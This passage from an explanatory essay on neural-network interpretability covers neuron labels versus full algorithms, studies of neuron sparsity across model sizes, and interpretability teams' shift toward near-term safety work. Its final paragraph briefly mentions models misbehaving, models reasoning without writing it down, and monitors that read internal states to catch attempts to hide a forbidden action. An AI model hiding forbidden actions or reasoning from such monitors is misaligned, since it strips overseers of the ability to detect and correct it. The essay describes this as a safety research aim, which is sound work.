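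The figures of 90% and 0.01% are compatible, because knowing a neuron's main job tells us much less than knowing how the network computes its answers. In the network with ten weights, one neuron responds when the second number is larger and the other when the first is. Those labels would fit just as well if both values of r were 1.1, but the network would then get about one list in 66 wrong instead of one in 13,000. To predict the error rate, we need the exact rule that combines the two neurons, which the labels don't include. Similarly, the features found in routing solvers don't give us a route-planning algorithm.

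Further studies in November supported parts of Cammarata's claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse (few matter at a time), concisely describable and predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once to a language model's output in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so an explanation of how it recalls one fact has to cover many neurons, even if they are readable.

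The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the selected parts of one model, which raised its prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone writing out the computation would have to explain how all of those neurons work together.

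Two large interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct safety benefits. Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact, but it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

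Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate why models misbehave and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Addressing these problems doesn't require a complete algorithm. For example, a monitor that reads a model's internal states can be useful if it reliably detects attempts to hide a forbidden action, even if nobody can write out the rest of the computation.
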